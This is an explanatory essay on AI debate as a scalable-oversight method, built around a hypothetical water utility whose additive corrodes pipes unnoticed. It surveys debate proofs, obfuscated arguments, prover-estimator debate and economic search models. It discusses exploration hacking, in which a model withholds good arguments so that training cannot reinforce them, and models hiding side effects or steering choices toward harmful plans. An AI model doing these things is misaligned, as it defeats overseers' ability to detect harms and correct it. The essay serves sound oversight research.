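# Whether AI debaters will raise harms that neither was trained to look for

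## What AI debate is, and how a harm can go unmentioned

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards each model for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. It is a form of scalable oversight, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as using AI systems, as they improve, to help people supervise those systems' training.

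In its simplest form the game runs like this:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the answers and the statements and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but can now choose between the two places despite knowing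 little about them.

That exchange leaves out a great deal by design, including the beaches, the Alaskan summer and Hawaii. All the possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks the line most likely to win, so the path they take is evidence about the branches they passed over. A good debate therefore normally leaves points out, and the judge has to assume that none of them was decisive. In the sense that matters for debate, an unmentioned harm is one that makes this assumption wrong, because it would have mattered to the judge and no debater raised it.

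Debate is meant for tasks that people can neither perform nor reliably grade. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture. They can grade others that they cannot perform. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed. For harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, even with an explanation attached. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

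Plans with slow consequences are also hard to grade because feedback is due before the outcome has happened. If people reward the plans they approve of, a model can learn to write plans that look good when they are graded. An overseer could ask the model to list its plan's side effects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long research plan from Google DeepMind, considers this and notes that the model might answer honestly or might hide them. Debate adds a second model that earns reward by exposing what the first one left out. Irving and colleagues also considered answers that run to a hundred pages, where the judge sees only the parts that the debaters reveal. The researchers expected an opponent to be able to warn of bad consequences in the parts the judge had not seen, provided their other claims about debate held.

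Debate training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces arguments, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make rewarded arguments more likely. Usually one model plays both sides. This is called self-play, and it had earlier produced very strong Go and chess players. Self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. The opponent also improves whenever the model does.

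Researchers now train models through debate as well as testing the format, according to the overview of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup at Google DeepMind, in which a single Gemini model takes both roles under different prompts. As Alice it solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob it is a critic, a debater whose only task is to attack one proposal. The judge is a weaker Gemini model that stays unchanged throughout training. It reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Both debaters reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning, so a debater can think of a consideration that never reaches the judge.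 The critic also has little space, with a word limit that ranges from 50 to 150 depending on the run.

Training aims at an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could win more often by changing how it argues. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on such a state. The paper notes that the equilibrium concerns a model's general policy across all debates, not its moves in any single one. It also distinguishes a local equilibrium, where training has stopped finding improvements, from a global one, where neither side has a better way of arguing. Training can get stuck in a local equilibrium.

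Irving and colleagues hoped that, at equilibrium, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, "trying to uncover details or counterarguments the other agent missed". This hope depended on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they called an empirical matter. Their complexity proofs concern idealised players. In the announcement, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had no guarantee self-play would reach the best possible play.

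The central claim gives less support for omissions than it seems to. An opponent can attack a lie because it is a statement, but if nobody has mentioned a harm, there is no statement to attack and somebody has to raise the harm unprompted.

### A water utility with two plans

In a hypothetical case, a water utility must choose between plan A and plan B for treating its supply. A new additive slowly corrodes the pipes, and the damage shows only after six years. Alice argues for plan A and Bob for plan B. The judge is the utility's board, which has no chemist and no time to read either plan in full.

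In version one, only plan A uses the additive, so the corrosion is a strong reason to choose plan B. In version two, both plans use it, in the same dose and the same kind of pipe, so the corrosion is a reason to adopt neither plan as written. The board would want to know about the corrosion in both versions.

In version one, Bob can win by raising the corrosion. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater who is behind may look for subtle arguments that have some chance of changing the result, or may turn to misleading ones instead. In version two, the corrosion hurts Bob's plan exactly as much as Alice's, so raising it gives him no advantage.

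A small formal model shows the difference precisely. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe a "feature debate", in which the world is a list of facts, each statement reveals one true fact, and the judge forms a belief from the revealed facts alone. Write *a* and *b* for the two debaters' numerical answers and *j* for the judge's final estimate. Alice's payoff is then

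$$u_A = |j - b| - |j - a|,$$

and Bob's is the same number with the sign reversed. Each debater gains by ending up closer to the judge than its opponent does.

Suppose the question is how much better plan A is than plan B. In version one, revealing the corrosion pulls *j* down towards Bob's answer, and Bob gains what Alice loses. In version two, the corrosion lowers the value of both plans equally, so revealing it doesn't change *j* or either debater's payoff. Kovařík and Carey allow for this in a parenthesis: one debater will welcome any shift in the judge's belief and the other will oppose it, or else both will be indifferent. Their judge also takes each fact at face value, ignoring the debaters' reasons for choosing it, and so infers nothing from what they leave out.

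In version two, neither debater has a reason to raise the corrosion, because the board can choose only between two plans that share it. Fairly small changes to the rules would give Bob a reason. If the board asked only whether plan A is fit to adopt, with Bob as critic, he would gain by raising the corrosion even though plan B shares it. The 2018 game also lets debaters choose their own answers, so Bob could propose a third plan without the additive and win on this point.

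### Why nobody mentions the corrosion

Suppose the debate ends without anyone mentioning the corrosion. A board that trusts the method will reason that plan A probably has no serious fault, because Bob stood to gain by finding one and didn't. This inference is good only if Bob can see the fault, has learned to make arguments of that sort, and would gain from making this one. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two hold.

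First, the debaters may be unable to see the harm. Perhaps nobody has ever tested the additive on this alloy, or only a retired engineer remembers what the pipes are made of. Bob would then stay silent in both versions, because Bob does not know the argument that would win. Self-play makes such shared blind spots likely, because what the model cannot work out as Alice it will usually fail to work out as Bob. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan, points out that even an overseer who learned everything a system knew, including habits of judgment it cannot put into words, would get no warning of side effects the system did not know about, such as the unexpectedly destructive properties of a newly designed compound. Google DeepMind classes such cases as mistakes and expects more capable systems to make fewer of them. Where developers need greater assurance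 against severe harm, its suggestions include keeping AI systems out of extreme-stakes settings or deploying them carefully in stages. Staged deployment is sensible for many products, but a trial of this additive would have to run for six years to reveal anything.

Two debaters can be at equilibrium, meaning that neither could win more often by arguing differently, and still share a blind spot. This happens when neither can produce the better argument.

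A related difficulty is the obfuscated argument, in which both debaters can tell that a chain of reasoning contains a flaw but don't have enough computation to find it. Bob might know that Alice's forty-step case for the additive goes wrong somewhere but be unable to say where. He could still tell the board that something is wrong, whereas with a true blind spot neither debater would raise the problem at all.

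The model may instead know the chemistry. Asked directly what the additive does to iron over ten years, it answers correctly. But in its training debates, arguments about price and disruption usually won, and it never happened to argue from slow chemical damage. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries, so an argument it never makes earns no reward, however good it is. The problem is too little exploration, meaning that the model didn't try enough different arguments for the good ones to be rewarded. In version one, Bob's silence then means that training has stopped short of a global equilibrium, since Bob could win more often by arguing differently. More varied training might fix this.

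Buhl and colleagues worry about a deliberate form of the same failure, exploration hacking, in which a model avoids some well-rewarded strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a model might not use good counterarguments that it does not want people to know about. Their case for debate therefore needs "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not know how to obtain these guarantees. One of their early ideas is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward then barely falls, that is some evidence that Alice was not holding back. This might also reveal winning arguments that Bob had overlooked.

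Exploration won't get a harm mentioned if raising it doesn't help a debater win. In version two, Bob may try the corrosion argument during training, find that it changes no votes, and learn to use its few statements on something else. By the time of the real debate, both debaters may have the corrosion in their private reasoning, but neither gains by telling the board. This silence is consistent with equilibrium, and it can persist even when both debaters are perfectly informed, as Kovařík and Carey's basic model assumes they are. Having nothing to gain is enough to keep a debater quiet about a known harm, though economists have found other reasons too.

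Version one can also go wrong in this way if only Alice knows about the corrosion, having worked it out while drafting plan A. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it runs, and thought this would make intentional lies trivial to discover. It might well reveal the corrosion to Bob in version one, but in version two Bob already knows about it.

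The word "corrosion" never appears in the transcript in any of these cases, so the board's advisers would need to run further tests to tell them apart. They could ask the model directly about the additive and old pipes. If it still doesn't know about the corrosion, it has a blind spot. If it does know, they could rerun the debate with a version of plan B that leaves out the additive. If Bob then raises the corrosion, the payoff had kept it from doing so before. If Bob still doesn't mention it, the more likely explanation is that training never taught it to argue that way.

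If a debater raises a harm and the judge dismisses it, that is a separate failure from the harm going unmentioned. Bob says that the additive will eat through the pipes, Alice cites a two-year trial that found no damage, and the board sides with Alice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) makes the same distinction. It notes that answers will get worse if debaters cannot think of important arguments, but sets that problem aside to ask whether people are good enough as judges. A more careful board might not dismiss the harm, and another round might let Bob explain that a two-year trial is too short to rule out damage in year six. Neither would help if nobody had made the argument. Kovařík and Carey mention letting the judge ask questions. The board could then ask what happens to the pipes in year six, but it would have to think of the question itself.

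Proofs can show what ideal debaters would raise under stated assumptions, and economic models can show when a rival profits from finding and reporting bad news. Debate experiments with an answer key can show whether arguing helps a judge catch errors the experimenters already knew about. Training experiments can show how widely AI models search when they are trained with rewards, and tests with material removed can show whether models notice that something is missing. Measuring how often models make the same errors can show how often one catches what another missed. Audits and case reports can show how well people and models do when nobody knows beforehand what there is to find.

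## What the proofs about debate assume about search

The theory of debate comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program *H* that reads a question and some statements and outputs yes or no. *H* must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so they never overlook a winning argument. The theorem therefore assumes the thorough search that real debaters would have to learn.

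### Perfect play

A judge working alone can answer only the questions that *H* can answer directly. One debater extends the range to questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. To show that a school's exams fit into one week, for example, Alice supplies a timetable and the judge looks for clashes. Adding Bob gives the formula

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

In words, there is an *x* for which the judge says yes whatever *y* is. At the water utility, *q* might be whether plan A is fit to adopt, *x* is Alice's case for it, and *y* is anything Bob might say against it.

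The board hears only one of the possible replies, but that reply can stand for the rest because of how Bob chose it. Bob wants the board to say no, so if any reply would get a no, he gives that one. If the board still says yes, no reply could have changed its mind. "For all *y*" therefore amounts to assuming that Bob has, in effect, searched every reply. If he thought of only twelve objections and gave the best, the board has learned only that none of those twelve would have changed its mind.

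Longer debates add more pairs of "there is" and "for all". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and running a physical simulation for an exponential number of steps. They offered the result as an analogy and did not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE.

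In their holiday example, two statements are enough to find the best destination in the world, provided the traveller can compare any two destinations once someone has named them. If Alice names anywhere but the best, Bob names somewhere better and wins, so Alice can win only by opening with the best. A traveller who hears only about Alaska and Bali still learns something about Hawaii, because Bob would have named it if it had been his best reply. When a destination has a hidden drawback, such as the passport that won't arrive in time, the debate needs more statements. It ends when a debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement would change the traveller's mind.

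In a debate like this, if hearing about the corrosion would turn the board against plan A, a perfect Bob will raise it or give another reply that works as well. The six-year delay makes no difference to him. If nothing he raises changes the board's mind, the board can conclude that no reply would have.

This guarantee covers only the question the board asked, so if the board is choosing between two plans that both use the additive, even perfect debaters may not mention the corrosion. The guarantee also depends on *H*, because a warning is decisive only if the judge can tell on hearing it that it is true. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. If no test of the additive on old iron exists, the board may be in the same position, unable to tell a true warning from a false one.

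### Six years in twelve steps

Delayed harms look like a natural use for the PSPACE result, because the proof covers long simulations. Suppose the utility has an agreed rule for calculating the condition of its pipes tomorrow from their condition today. Six years is about 2,190 days, too many for the board to check one by one. Alice claims that the pipes will still be sound at the end and states their condition at the halfway point. If she is wrong about the end, at least one half contains an error. Bob names a half that he says contains one, Alice states the condition at the middle of that half, and they continue. After at most twelve halvings they disagree about a single day, and the board checks that day against the rule. Doubling the period adds one more halving.

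Bob has to do much more than the board. To say which half contains the error, he must know the true condition of the pipes at the midpoint, and in general he can know this only by running the simulation himself. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that in the 2018 protocol, Bob must work out directly which part of Alice's argument is wrong, which can take far more computation than Alice needed to divide the argument into parts. Unlike debaters with unlimited computing power, real debaters can't ignore this extra computation.

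The method also checks Alice only against the agreed rule. If the rule has no term for the reaction between the additive and iron, all 2,190 days will pass inspection and the forecast of sound pipes will stand. This can't happen in the theorem, because *H* is correct by definition. A utility would have to check for itself whether its rule left something out.

Halving fails completely when the future is random. Suppose that each week a pit in the pipe wall is equally likely to deepen or stay the same, and Alice reports which happened. She can report that the pit stayed the same every week for six years. Each week of her story is possible on its own, so Bob has no step to object to, even though the whole story is about as likely as a fair coin landing heads 313 times in a row.

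Irving and colleagues discussed several repairs but left the problem open. If the question fixes the random numbers in advance, the simulation becomes deterministic and the theorem applies again, but they thought that practical models probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, especially if the process is chaotic. Bob could also look for a quantity that behaves implausibly, such as the number of weeks in which the pit deepened in the pipe example, but they did not think that such a quantity always exists. Or Bob could present a second history, just as plausible week by week, in which the pipes fail, but a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a fair forecast.

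### Flaws that neither debater can find

Practical debaters will at best play almost perfectly. Irving and colleagues hoped that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument". Even if they are right, missing one argument is enough to leave the corrosion out of the debate. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Alice could then say that nobody can yet forecast what the additive will do to old pipes. But they saw that if Alice should admit ignorance and doesn't, and Bob can't win by pointing this out, the overseers may never learn of it.

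*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a more specific weakness, found in experiments where people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The researchers had changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. Those changes did not stop obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debated answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, argues that it implies the answer, and then supports it with another claim chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached something true or gathered enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

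Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a very large number that computers can easily show is composite but nobody knows how to factor. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. To identify a false one, the honest debater would have to know something about where the factors lie, and finding this out reliably would amount to factoring the number. Splitting the range further leaves the same problem within a smaller range.

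A judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are long too. In the physics debates, partly expanded honest arguments already contained dozens of claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final claim to reach the right verdict. If a dishonest argument has one bad step in a thousand, a judge who checks a single step at random will almost always pick a sound one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short or would stay correct unless many of its steps were wrong, because only then would random checking turn up a flaw if the conclusion were wrong.

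A model cannot always write out its whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach its answer in a few steps of its own even when the version a person could check is too long for it to produce.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed new debate rules that remove most of the advantage of obfuscation. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the claims Alice lists. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks Bob has set too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. At the last level, a human judgment settles the matter. Alice's reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly.

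Suppose Alice lists ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick out the false one and would usually fail. Under the newer rules, he can give each claim a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks will probably be true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth and she gains little. If she hides the flaw again one level down, his error shrinks to about a hundredth. Alice can't win just by making the flaw hard to find, because she now has to find an error in Bob's estimates.

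The paper proves that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all the smaller questions and her argument is stable. It also proves that a dishonest Alice loses on average to a suitable Bob, even if her argument is unstable. An argument is stable when small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot greatly change its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's true answer is flipped with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A July 2026 revision corrected this definition after three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem.

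Majority votes are fairly stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority means overturning a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument whose parts must all be true is much less stable, because one false part makes the whole argument fail, so ρ is 40 for an argument with forty parts.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by some of the same researchers, uses this number, ρ, to measure how much searching a debate needs. In its protocol, Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that claim. If Alice's overall answer is wrong, he catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With two levels, his chance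 is at least one in 16 when ρ is 4, but may be only one in 1,600 when ρ is 40. The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human verdicts and cannot look inside the process that produces them.

Claims of safety tend to be fragile. Plan A is safe only if the water stays clean, the supply holds up, the pipes last and so on, so any one failure makes it unsafe. Under both sets of rules, Alice may lose with such an argument even when the plan is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of caution. To do better, Alice would need overlapping evidence, such as thirty pilot schemes, most of which would have to be wrong to change the conclusion.

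But the thirty pilots might all have lasted two years. Then every report of "no damage" could be true and the pipes could still fail in year six. Bob can't win under either protocol by finding a false claim here, because Alice hasn't made one. The proofs assume that this situation doesn't arise. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the debaters start from an agreed rule for combining the smaller answers. The paper requires that the rule give the right overall answer whenever the smaller answers are right, and that people can easily verify that it does. A false conclusion therefore always has a false smaller answer for Bob to find. If Alice's list lacks a question about year six, the theorem relies on the people who check the rule to notice before the search begins.

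### A harm that nobody suspects

Both debaters can run a quick test that shows RSA-2048 has factors, so Bob knows to keep some doubt in his estimates. He has no comparable sign that the additive attacks iron, and this difference matters for all these protocols. Barnes and Christiano set out to address harms that come from misalignment rather than incompetence, where the model knows what its plan will do and knows that people won't like it. Harms that the model has not foreseen were outside their aim.

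Prover-estimator debate may still help a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who can't see a bug but can tell from the program's structure where bugs are likely, and so asks for more tests. If Alice's list includes the claim that the pipes will last twenty years, Bob might give it a probability of only 80 per cent because new additives sometimes have surprising effects. Alice would then have to bring evidence about the pipes. But if her list covers only price, taste and supply, Bob has no claim about the pipes to doubt.

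The proof also requires only that Alice cannot, on average, tell Bob's probabilities apart from the truth, and the researchers construct such a Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. This standard makes sense when the danger is that Alice will exploit a weakness in Bob's estimates, but she can't exploit a harm she can't see. Suppose that three plans in every hundred carry such a harm. If Alice called every plan safe, she would be right 97 times in a hundred, and Bob would be perfectly calibrated if he gave every plan a 97 per cent chance of being safe. The guarantee would hold, but nobody would know which plans were harmful.

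The guarantee that an honest Alice can win also requires a condition the paper calls provability. Some available debater must be able to correctly answer every smaller question the argument could raise, on all but a small share of inputs. The researchers describe this as the AI in some sense knowing the answer. If the argument depends on what the additive does to the pipes, and nobody can say what that is, the condition fails for that plan.

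### The safety case and its ideal process

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to build these results into an argument that a developer could use to show that a particular system is safe. Their 2025 sketch compares debate with an ideal process called M, because a developer can't check the system's answers directly. For every question, M would produce every possible argument and counterargument, follow each line of argument to its end and ask a simulated human judge about each one. M would take too much computation to run, and debate is meant to reach the same answers with far less.

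The comparison splits the problem into two claims. The first is that, at equilibrium, the system's answers must match M's apart from small disturbances. The second is that M's answers must be mostly true even with those disturbances. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate would lead to a proof of the first claim. They did not yet know how to show that the answers would stay correct under small disturbances, as the second claim requires, and they left the space for that evidence blank.

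M's search would certainly include the sentence "the additive will eat through the pipes in six years", its opposite, and every argument that anyone could make for either. But M expands arguments and runs no tests on pipes, so its verdict depends on whether the existing evidence allows a judge to prefer the true sentence. Buhl and colleagues raise the related worry that people and models learn some things only through long experience and can't defend them step by step. The retired engineer who distrusts the additive but can't say why might lose every branch of M's debate.

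The sketch's running example is an AI system that does research inside a closed datacentre and sends out a paper at the end. Before anyone relies on the paper, debaters argue several times about questions such as whether it contains any false claims. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues admit that this might not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading. Debating the system's individual actions as it works would help somewhat, but they say other methods might be needed for "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors". For example, a long-term maintenance plan could easily combine a slightly higher dose of additive, a slightly longer gap between inspections and a slightly cheaper alloy, each of which would survive a debate on its own.

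Barnes and Christiano had already encountered the problem of true but misleading claims in their human debates, and they changed the rules to deal with it. Their debaters could argue about individual claims and also about which side's answer looked better in light of all the claims together. This lets Bob object when the individual claims are true but the overall impression is false, though he still has to notice what is wrong with that impression.

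Many different plans may satisfy a request equally well, and a model with an aim of its own could pick a harmful plan that serves it. UK AISI's alignment team described a possible remedy, which it calls unexploitable search, in its 2025 research agenda. The team hopes to find an algorithm that randomises the choice so that the model can't steer it. This would make it harder for the model to choose the corrosive additive on purpose, but if all the plans it can think of use the additive, a random choice among them will use it too.

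Buhl and colleagues also limited their argument to settings where a few mistakes do little damage and frequent retraining stops the system from drifting. A water supply doesn't fit those conditions well. One bad decision could damage the whole network, and retraining would rely on verdicts from debates, so if no debate raised a harm, retraining would not correct for it until the pipes began to leak. Buhl and colleagues themselves judged that their sketch is not a strong argument with current techniques. The proofs also describe equilibria, as UK AISI notes in its agenda, so a developer would still need the missing exploration guarantees.

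### When the debaters have to learn what wins

Most of the theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that this leaves out the training. They also suspect that an AI's advantage over people will come less from raw computation than from having learned facts about the world that people don't know. The corrosion would be one such fact.

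In this model, two debaters face one question after another. Alice, the proposer, gives an answer and an argument. Bob, the responder, replies, and both then see the judge's verdict. They never see the true answer, and they know only that the judge is one of a list of possible judges. Alice's answer counts as a mistake whenever it is wrong, even if she wins the round.

Their ninth theorem uses about the smallest example possible. There is one question, which comes up in every round, with two possible answers, yes and no. Alice has two arguments available and Bob has two replies, also yes and no. One of Alice's arguments is strong and the other weak, but she doesn't know which is which. The judge's verdicts look like this:

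| Alice uses | Verdict if Bob replies "no" | Verdict if Bob replies "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The strong argument | The true answer | The true answer |
| The weak argument | No | Yes |

The judge gives the true answer when Alice's argument is strong, whatever Bob says, and follows Bob when it is weak. Bob can therefore win by contradicting Alice whenever she gives a wrong answer with a weak argument.

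Alice can choose from four combinations of answer and argument. A sensible strategy is to try them in random order, keeping each one until it loses. Only the true answer with the strong argument is safe against every reply. That combination is equally likely to be her first, second, third or fourth choice, so even if Bob makes her lose with every other combination she tries, she expects to lose at most (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 rounds, however long the debates go on.

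Now suppose that Bob always agrees with Alice. She has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case the judge follows Bob and she wins. She then has no reason to change, so she gives the wrong answer in every later round. Over 1,000 rounds, this case alone adds 250 expected mistakes. She could also start with the wrong answer and the strong argument, lose once, and then switch to the wrong answer and the weak argument. Including that case brings the expected total to about 333. Bob had a winning reply available in every round she won with the wrong answer, but because he never tried it, her record of wins would make her look like an excellent debater.

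This Bob counts as optimal only by the theorem's measure. Lechner and colleagues first consider debaters who minimise their losses in the worst case. For Bob, the worst case is an Alice who always gives the true answer with an argument that nobody can refute. Every Bob loses every round against her, so all possible strategies tie for best, including agreeing with everything.

The researchers fix this by scoring the debaters on regret. Bob's regret is the number of rounds he lost minus the number that no reply could have won. He now does badly if he always agrees, because each round he could have won adds to his regret. Bob has no regret if he always contradicts Alice, and her expected number of mistakes against him is then at most 1.5, compared with at least 250 in 1,000 rounds before.

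The repair provably works in general within their model. If no reply could have beaten Alice in a round, her answer was true, so mistakes can occur only in rounds where some reply could have beaten her. In each of those rounds, either Alice lost, which adds to her regret, or Bob lost when he could have won, which adds to his. The number of mistakes therefore can't exceed the sum of their regrets.

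The idea would be harder to put into practice. To calculate Bob's regret in a debate about plan A, a developer would have to know whether some reply would have beaten Alice. If Bob lost without mentioning the pipes, the developer would need to know about the corrosion to penalize him for the omission. In the two-reply example, the developer can try both replies, but in an open-ended debate, finding out whether Bob missed a winning reply requires the same search Bob was supposed to do.

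### Rivals and partners

Their tenth theorem shows that scoring by regret is still not enough to guarantee learning. The example used to prove it has one special question, with a fixed but unknown answer, and an endless supply of ordinary questions, whose answer is always no. On the special question, the judge announces the true answer whatever the debaters say. On each ordinary question, Alice is sure of winning only if she correctly guesses a hidden bit. If she guesses wrong, Bob can beat her even though her answer is right.

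Nobody can guess fresh random bits better than half the time, so if every question is an ordinary one, any Alice loses half the rounds on average. This sets the lowest worst-case regret she can achieve. An Alice who also answers the special question at random each time, ignoring the judge's earlier verdicts, still loses half the rounds on average at worst, so by this measure she is as good as any other. If the special question then comes up 1,000 times in a row, she gets it wrong about 500 times on average. Bob has no regret, because he refutes her whenever he can. Two debaters who cooperated to learn the answers would make at most one mistake, because they would remember the judge's first verdict on the special question.

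This failure is highly artificial. The bad Alice keeps guessing at a question that one verdict has already settled, which the scoring rule allows but does not require. An Alice who remembered the verdict would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake, even against the same Bob. The theorem shows that a debater can be optimal in the worst case and still learn nothing, so worst-case regret is too loose a standard for training debaters. This is a weaker result than Lechner and colleagues suggest when they introduce it by saying that learning can be impossible for adversaries and easy for partners.

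The example in the ninth theorem shows the risk of a criterion that gives Bob no reason to try contradicting Alice. It does not estimate how often real debaters stay stuck. If Bob were trained on his actual results against Alice, he would probably try contradicting her soon, since he has only two replies to choose from, and he would be rewarded as soon as he did.

Another construction, from the paper's work on unreliable judges, is closer to the problem of finding one particular harm. The debaters face a single question and have a list of possible arguments. The true answer may be no. If it is yes, the judge will say yes only when a debater uses one particular argument from the list. If the list has 100 arguments, two cooperating debaters can each try a different one in every round and finish the list in 50 rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make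 25 mistakes and none afterwards.

In a harder version, the judge wrongly dismisses the right argument the first ten times it comes up. The debaters can no longer cross an argument off the list after one failure, and the paper's lower bound on expected mistakes rises to about 250 for any learning method. A judge who dismisses a true warning can therefore affect later debates in training as well. If Bob raises the corrosion early on and the board dismisses it, he has some evidence that it is not worth raising again. Even in this version, the debaters begin with a complete list of arguments, which includes the right one.

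## Economic models of when a rival looks for bad news and reports it

Real debaters have to search for the right argument because nobody gives them a complete list, and any resources they use on the search can't go to something else. Economists have long studied this problem in courts, government budgets and markets, where people with opposed interests decide whether to look for bad news and whether to report it.

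### When a search pays

Take version one of the water utility's choice, where only plan A uses the additive, and suppose the debaters are evenly matched. Bob, who argues for plan B, wins half the time. If he found the corrosion and told the board, he would win nine times in ten. Write *p* for the chance that a search turns up such a harm, *g* for the gain in his chance of winning, and *c* for the cost of the search, which is the chance of winning he gives up by neglecting his other arguments. Searching pays when

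$$p\,g > c.$$

If *p* is 0.02, *g* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.01, then *pg* is 0.008, which is less than *c*, so Bob does better not to look. Over 1,000 debates, looking every time would win him about eight extra debates and lose him ten.

A search cost applies to AI debaters because a model's private reasoning has a limited length, and the critics in Google DeepMind's training runs also had a tight word limit. A debater that examines the pipes therefore has less room to examine the price. A trained debater doesn't calculate whether a search is worthwhile. Reinforcement learning approximates that calculation by strengthening habits that win more often on average, but the signal for searching is weak. Training can easily reward Bob's argument when he raises the corrosion and wins, but it is harder to reward the search that found it, because on average 49 searches in 50 find nothing and the one that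 succeeds has to make up for the rest.

The formula leaves out the size of the harm. If the corrosion would cost the utility £50 million, a 2 per cent chance of learning about it in time is worth up to £1 million, which would pay for a lot of computing. Bob receives none of that, and he gains the same 0.4 whether the damage is £5 million or £500 million, unless the larger figure makes the board more likely to side with him. He may do better to check whether plan A makes the water smell. If he has a 30 per cent chance of finding a smell, and mentioning it raises his chance of winning by only 0.05, then *pg* is 0.015 and the search is worthwhile for him.

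Delay tends to lower *g*. Board members can check how the water smells that afternoon but not what a pipe will look like in six years, and Alice can cite her two-year trial. If the corrosion argument raised Bob's chance of winning by only 0.1, he would need better than a one-in-ten chance of finding it for the search to be worthwhile. But a frightening harm that doesn't exist may have a large *g* if the board can't check it.

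### Why a losing debater looks harder

The same formula also provides an argument for rivalry. Suppose plan B is expensive and Bob expects to win only one debate in ten. Finding the corrosion would still raise his chance of winning to nine in ten, so *g* is now 0.8, *pg* is 0.016, and the search is worthwhile. He would probably also give up less by searching, since the arguments he would be neglecting weren't working. If he already expected to win 85 per cent of the time, he would gain only 0.05 and wouldn't search.

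Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and may start a large fight. The fight lowers the player's expected final score but gives some chance of winning, which is all that counts. To discourage similar misleading gambles in debate, they consider letting the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1, with Bob receiving the negative of that score.

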